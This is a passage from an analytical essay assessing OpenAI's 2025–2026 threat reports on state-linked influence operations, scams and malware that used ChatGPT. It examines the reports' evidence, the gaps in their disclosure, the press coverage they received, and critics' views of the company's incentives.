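OpenAI later put individual case studies on its website, and at least one differs from the original. In June 2025 it reported that the "Sneer Review" accounts had criticised a Taiwanese game, "Reversed Front". The summary of the web version, OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), refers instead to "a Taiwanese social media influencer". The main text still describes the game, so the summary is probably a mistake.

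More importantly, the original report called the activity "likely China-origin", but the web version's title drops "likely". The web version also leaves out how many comments ChatGPT wrote for one TikTok video, which was OpenAI's best evidence of fake engagement. The original reports are therefore the better source for checking OpenAI's claims.

### Did ChatGPT give attackers new capabilities?

OpenAI wrote in October that it had found no evidence that its models gave threat actors "novel offensive capabilities". It had reached similar conclusions about the cyber cases in its February and June reports. This may be the most reassuring finding in the reports, and it rests on OpenAI's logs alone. To check it, outsiders would need to see what users asked for and received.

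The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI usually tested whether a user could have found the same help in public sources. Learning from those sources takes time and skill, so a model could pass this test and still make an attacker much more productive. OpenAI acknowledged that the "Phish and Scripts" group sought fewer language errors, faster coding and quicker fixes when something failed. Those are considerable advantages for a group that sends phishing emails in several languages.

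In its October summary, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" of new capabilities. In the "Phish and Scripts" case, it went further and wrote that its model "did not introduce" any. The first wording is easier to defend because OpenAI could not see what people did with the code elsewhere. Both statements apply only to the users OpenAI caught and the models they had in 2025.

### The scam estimate

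OpenAI also estimated in October that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It did not explain its method, the period covered, or whether it counted messages, conversations or users. "Up to" gives only an upper limit, so the true ratio could be much lower.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises. People who ask whether a text message is a scam are easy to identify, but a scammer who asks for a translation may look like any other user. If there are three scam checks for every recognised scam, and OpenAI recognises half of all scams, the true ratio is 1.5 to one. If it recognises a third, the two uses are equally common.

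OpenAI also wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". If both figures count the same thing, scammers must be using ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month, though OpenAI did not give this estimate. To illustrate the benefit, OpenAI included a screenshot of ChatGPT correctly identifying a scam text that one of its investigators had pasted in. It did not report how often ChatGPT wrongly told someone that a scam was safe.

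### How OpenAI chose its cases

In its October report, OpenAI said the section on Chinese government-linked users was based on "a selection of our disruptions", and it introduced the report's cases as examples. It did not say how it chose them. It may have favoured new tactics, cases that were safe to publish or subjects of political interest, and each of these choices would give a different picture of misuse.

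Because of this, readers can learn from the cases what some threat actors did, but they can't tell from the totals how common it was. In June OpenAI pointed out that four of its ten cases probably originated in China, which doesn't mean that 40% of the misuse it found came from there. In October it wrote that it had "increasingly" disrupted threat actors who used several AI models. That could be because more threat actors were doing this, or because investigators had started looking for it.

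### The dispute over missing indicators

Security researchers complained most loudly about missing indicators in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign. They said that without indicators, defenders could not search their own networks for the intruders or test Anthropic's account.

The point about defenders applies to OpenAI too, especially to "ScopeCreep" and to an October case about a Russian-speaking malware developer. OpenAI did not link either case to another company's published research. For "Phish and Scripts", defenders can at least start from what Proofpoint and Volexity published. The point about credibility applies less to OpenAI, because Anthropic was describing something new, whereas OpenAI mostly reported that hackers had used ChatGPT to do familiar work faster.

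There are good reasons to withhold some indicators. Published indicators can quickly lose their value, because an attacker can abandon a server or domain within hours of seeing it in a report. Publishing them can also alert people whom investigators are still watching. Threat actors do seem to follow public discussion of how to spot them. OpenAI found scammers asking ChatGPT to remove em-dashes after months of online discussion of em-dashes as a sign of AI writing. Privacy is another reason, since chat logs can contain victims' messages, and an email address on a banned account may belong to someone whose identity the user stole.

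These reasons justify withholding transcripts and account details, but they are weaker for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which contains no user data. Once OpenAI has banned the accounts and a host has removed the files, the developer presumably knows that someone has noticed. An old indicator may no longer block an attack, but an organisation can still search past records for it, and a researcher can use it to check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI could publish such indicators a few months late and avoid most of the risk.

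### Later reports and disclosure laws

OpenAI's 2026 reports seem to follow much the same pattern. In October 2026, it described a Russian operation behind a supposed research centre in Latin America and gave it OpenAI's first Category 5 rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI named the centre and the fake persona who ran it. OpenAI again said it had informed "the relevant authorities".

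Outsiders can check a named front organisation in ways that a description of an unnamed "network" does not allow. For example, the banned accounts in an August 2026 case had promoted a think tank, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

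The law does little to force more disclosure. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed mandatory incident-reporting rules only for the Chinese companies in its comparison. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that detects misuse must promptly stop it and inform the authorities. In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. SB 53 is aimed at events such as a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also aimed at severe harm.

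A romance scam or a batch of fake comments would not normally qualify under either law, and probably none of OpenAI's 2025 cases would have. Even when a company must report an incident under SB 53, the report goes to state officials and is exempt from public-records requests.

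## How did the press and critics respond, and what did OpenAI stand to gain?

Far more people probably read news stories about OpenAI's findings than read the reports. Journalists could not see the chat logs, so they relied on the reports and on press calls with Nimmo. Several outlets covered the June 2025 report within about a day of its release, so their stories can be compared.

### Coverage of the June 2025 report

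Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more Chinese groups abusing ChatGPT for malicious use* (2025) opened with OpenAI's claim that a growing number of Chinese groups were using its technology for covert operations. All three of its examples were Chinese, and it left out the cases from Russia, Iran, the Philippines and Cambodia. It did report that the operations were generally small. China's foreign ministry did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment. According to Tech Monitor, the ministry told Reuters that there was "no basis" for OpenAI's claims, presumably after the first version of the story had appeared.

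Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Finds More Chinese Groups Using ChatGPT for Malicious Purposes* is a shorter version of the Reuters story that lacks the sentence about the operations' small scale. Its readers therefore did not learn that most of the operations had been minor. An editor may have cut the sentence, or Reuters may have added it later.

Bond (2025), in *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, covered more of the report for NPR, the American public radio network. Bond also led with China but mentioned the cases from other countries. Bond quoted only Nimmo, and the story does not mention any attempt to reach the Chinese government or an outside researcher. On the press call, Nimmo said that OpenAI had disrupted most of the operations early, before they reached many real people, and that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes". Reuters had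 reported the small scale but not this second point, which matters more for understanding what AI adds to propaganda.

Axios led its article *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) with North Korea, writing that the findings suggested the country was "advancing its use of AI tools". That goes further than OpenAI, which had not established where the fraudulent job applicants were.

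### "Likely run by the Chinese government"

A photo caption with Bond's story contains two errors. It refers to "10 influence operations", but OpenAI's ten cases also included malware, a job scam and fraudulent job applications. It also says that four of them "were likely run by the Chinese government". OpenAI had written only that four of the ten likely originated in China, which could also be true of an operation run by a private company in Shanghai. Bond's own text has the correct wording, so somebody else may have written the caption.

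Other people also read more into the reports than OpenAI had written. *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, discussed the operators who had posed as journalists and consultants. It called what OpenAI saw in their prompts "strong evidence of Beijing's use of proxies". But OpenAI had found what looked like marketing material, which shows that somebody was looking for a client, but not that they had one.

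In February, Nukta's *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities* placed the banned accounts "in China and North Korea", although OpenAI had not established that anyone was in North Korea. The same story reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts it banned or when, a kind of gap that news stories rarely mention.

### Why more cases need not mean more misuse

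Bond quoted Nimmo's remark on the press call about "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics", which may be where Reuters got its "growing number". A growing range is not the same as a growing number, and neither would show that misuse was rising.

The number of cases OpenAI publishes depends on how many operations use ChatGPT, what share of them its investigators find, and what share of those it decides to write about. Suppose 40 operations are active and OpenAI publishes every one it finds. If it finds a tenth of them, it will publish four cases. If better software or a few more tips raise that share to a fifth, it will publish eight, although the misuse has not changed. If the number of ChatGPT users doubles, the number of abusive users could also rise even as their share falls.

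OpenAI published more case studies in June 2025 than in February or October, but this is little evidence that misuse peaked in June. To measure a trend, OpenAI could check a random sample of accounts in the same way every few months and publish the share that broke its rules.

### How The Record handled later reports

The Record, a cybersecurity news site owned by the security company Recorded Future, covered two of OpenAI's 2026 reports. *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* was about accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian blog. It repeated OpenAI's statement that "at least some" of the accounts probably originated in Russia, and added background from Russian independent media on Rybar's founders and funding.

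*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) was similarly careful about the October 2026 report. Antoniuk pointed out that OpenAI had not named any of the publications that ran articles by fake Iranian journalists, so readers knew they could not look the articles up. The headline also attributes the claim to OpenAI, whereas NPR's headline on the same report, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), presents it as fact.

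| Story | Who is quoted | Outside expert | Accused party approached | Hedges about responsibility | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2025 | Nobody by name | None | Yes, China's foreign ministry | Partly kept | Reported, but missing from the shorter version |
| Bond, June 2025 | Nimmo and OpenAI's report | None | Not mentioned | Mostly kept in the text, distorted in the caption | Reported |
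| The Record, on the February 2026 report | OpenAI's report | None | Not mentioned | Kept | Reported |
| Antoniuk, October 2026 | OpenAI's report | None | Not mentioned | Kept | Reported for the comments; some outlets had large audiences |

None of the four stories quotes an independent expert. Like the reporters, an expert could not have checked the chat logs, but could have warned that a list of selected cases cannot show a trend. Reporters can also gather their own evidence, as Quiroz-Gutierrez did from the think tank's supposed affiliates in the August 2026 case.

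### Bender's criticism

In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected to Bond's story. Bender correctly noted that Bond's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's reports, and argued that such reporting lets OpenAI present itself as "the good guy" and China as the enemy. In Bender's view, this helps OpenAI lobby against regulation by warning that rules would hold American companies back.

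OpenAI itself connected its reports to policy, linking near the start of both the June and October reports to proposals it had sent to the US government. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the October case study on users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, opens by citing OpenAI's submission to the White House science office and its aim of "building democratic AI", before presenting evidence of surveillance.

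The selection of cases supports Bender's argument less well. The 2025 reports also cover scammers in Cambodia and Nigeria with no apparent link to any state. Other cases involve commercial firms outside China, which were behind "High Five", the Ghana campaign and, in OpenAI's view, probably "Stop News". Bender also argued that the framing extends to "all Chinese people", but several of the targets OpenAI described were Chinese dissidents or Uyghurs. The news coverage emphasized China more than the reports did, though OpenAI's press call encouraged that emphasis.

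Bender's next complaint was that blaming foreign propagandists draws attention away from the company that made their tool. The reports do describe what ChatGPT wrote for the propagandists, often in embarrassing detail. But OpenAI usually judges harm by whether its models gave threat actors new capabilities, and that test is lenient toward OpenAI. Bender also claimed that text generators have few legitimate uses, which is hard to believe given how many people use them for ordinary work. The complaint about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because the maker of a useful product is still partly responsible for misuse it can foresee.

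Bender faulted OpenAI in particular for not adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, to its text. If outsiders could read the watermark, they could check some of OpenAI's matches between ChatGPT's output and published posts. Some users would still go undetected, because rewriting or translating text can weaken a watermark.

Bender also argued that stories about foreign propaganda minimise other harms, such as fraud by Americans and chatbots that worsen mental health crises. OpenAI did report on fraud, though none of its 2025 case studies covers an operation it traced to the United States. Harm to people using ChatGPT as intended is outside the scope of a threat report. That limit is reasonable, but a reader who relied only on these reports would get a flattering picture of OpenAI's safety record.

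Bender's strongest complaint is about surveillance. OpenAI can read conversations without a warrant, including information about people who never agreed to its terms, such as scammers' victims. It has also passed some of what it learned to authorities it did not name. Reading suspicious accounts is probably the only way to catch many of these scams, so there is a good case for doing it. That case would be stronger if someone outside the company could check how OpenAI uses this power.

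FDD wanted the US government to have more of this access. It proposed a formal partnership in which AI companies could give agencies the email addresses and phone numbers behind adversaries' accounts. This might help the police find the operators, but it would also make a wrong attribution more serious, because OpenAI's mistake could start a federal investigation of a user who today would only lose a ChatGPT account.

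### Marketing that is still useful

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, defended such reports against sceptical security professionals in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, written after Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign. Forrester agreed that the reports are marketing. Companies hesitate to buy AI because they don't trust it, and a vendor can use a threat report to tell them that it noticed a problem and stopped it. But Forrester argued that security teams would be foolish to ignore the reports, because "only the LLM providers have that visibility" (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT).

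*The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also recommends that AI companies report regularly, as social media companies already do, partly to create a public record of foreign influence activity.

Forrester is right that a self-interested report can contain true and useful information. However, if only the provider can see the activity, nobody else can easily tell when the provider is wrong. Forrester's audience also has its own reasons to like these reports. Forrester advised security leaders to use them as "ammo" when asking their boards for more money.

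The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called the June report a "brief window" into malicious use, because he expected threat actors to be running models on their own computers by the following year. His prediction was too early, since OpenAI was still catching Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators in 2026. But by then OpenAI had also reported that a Chinese programme of covert operations emphasised locally run Chinese models, whose users it cannot see. If the more careful operators leave first, OpenAI's cases will increasingly feature careless ones.

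### What OpenAI stood to gain and lose

Trust mattered a lot to a company that investors had recently valued at $300 billion, according to Reuters. Threat reports also give OpenAI something to show politicians. Forrester said one benefit of such reports is evidence that a company can regulate itself, and a government that believes this has less reason to impose rules.

Publishing the reports can also hurt OpenAI. Each one leads to headlines about criminals or spies using ChatGPT. A scam victim who sued OpenAI could cite the company's own account of how scammers used the product and ask why it had not acted sooner. Companies can choose to say nothing. When The Washington Times (2025) asked other companies about adversaries' use of their chatbots, Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond. OpenAI, whose report prompted the questions, got most of the unwelcome attention.

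Together, these incentives encourage OpenAI to publish, but more so for some cases than others. OpenAI gains most from publishing cases in which a foreign adversary tried something alarming, achieved little and lost its accounts. Many of the 2025 cases fit this description. Publishing a case in which investigators missed a successful operation for a year, or in which a large paying customer was responsible, would be much more damaging. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has had such cases.

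OpenAI published some things that a purely promotional report would have left out. It gave "Sponsored Discontent" a high rating for reach and admitted its mistake about "Stop News". According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Nimmo also told reporters that investigators got "just a glimpse" of how threat actors used a particular model. These admissions are good evidence that the investigators were trying to be accurate, but weaker evidence of how the company chose what to publish.

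### The June 2026 report on data centres

OpenAI's commercial interest was most direct in June 2026, when it reported on two likely Chinese operations that had used ChatGPT to comment on American technology policy. In one, "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators generated comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They based some of this material on genuine local reporting about a power grid operator's prices. In the other, "Tech and Tariffs", they attacked US tariffs. OpenAI connected the second operation to X accounts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI said was false.

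OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign or dishonest. The report calls data centres part of "a foundation of US technological leadership" but does not mention that OpenAI depends on them. OpenAI was also judging an accusation against itself, the claim about user data. None of the X accounts that made this claim appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to link them to the operation through reposts and similar behaviour on X, which is much weaker evidence than its usual matches between posts and ChatGPT text.

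To its credit, OpenAI described the debate over data centres as legitimate and found no sign that the operations had changed anyone's mind. It also disclosed that ChatGPT had given one user about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data for a system to monitor public opinion, but no help collecting the data.

OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The rating appears only in the section on "Tech and Tariffs", and OpenAI does not make clear whether it also covers the data-centre posts. OpenAI defined Category 1 as activity on one platform, but it had written earlier that the data-centre operators' material appeared on several, which on a strict reading of the scale would be Category 2. The difference hardly matters, since most of the posts got little or no engagement, but it does suggest that nobody checked the rating closely.

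It is harder to explain why operations with so little reach deserved their own report. A year earlier, STORM-2035 was also rated 1 and was one of ten cases in a report. OpenAI argued that the new operations mattered because they showed what Chinese operators were testing. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) noted that the campaigns did not seem to have worked, then made nearly the same argument under the heading "Why it matters".

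Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* added that three US senators had demanded answers from Amazon, Google and Meta about costs passed on to residential customers. It also quoted Nimmo: "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." Readers could see that Americans had reasons to worry about their bills that had nothing to do with China.

The most sceptical account was PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026), whose headline added that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". The article asked whether any of it mattered and quoted the Chinese embassy's statement to Reuters objecting to "groundless attacks or smears". It also warned that politicians who supported data centres were already blaming foreign interference for opposition to AI and would use the report regardless of its findings, though it did not say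 explicitly that OpenAI needs the data centres.

In The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, accused the Chinese Communist Party of trying to divide Americans over data centres, both through state media and by "more disguised methods". His accusation is compatible with what OpenAI found, but it leaves out how few people had seen the posts. A resident who objects to a data centre now has to answer the suggestion that the objection came from Beijing. OpenAI could have made that suggestion harder to exploit by stating its own interest on the first page and asking an independent research group to review the evidence before publication.
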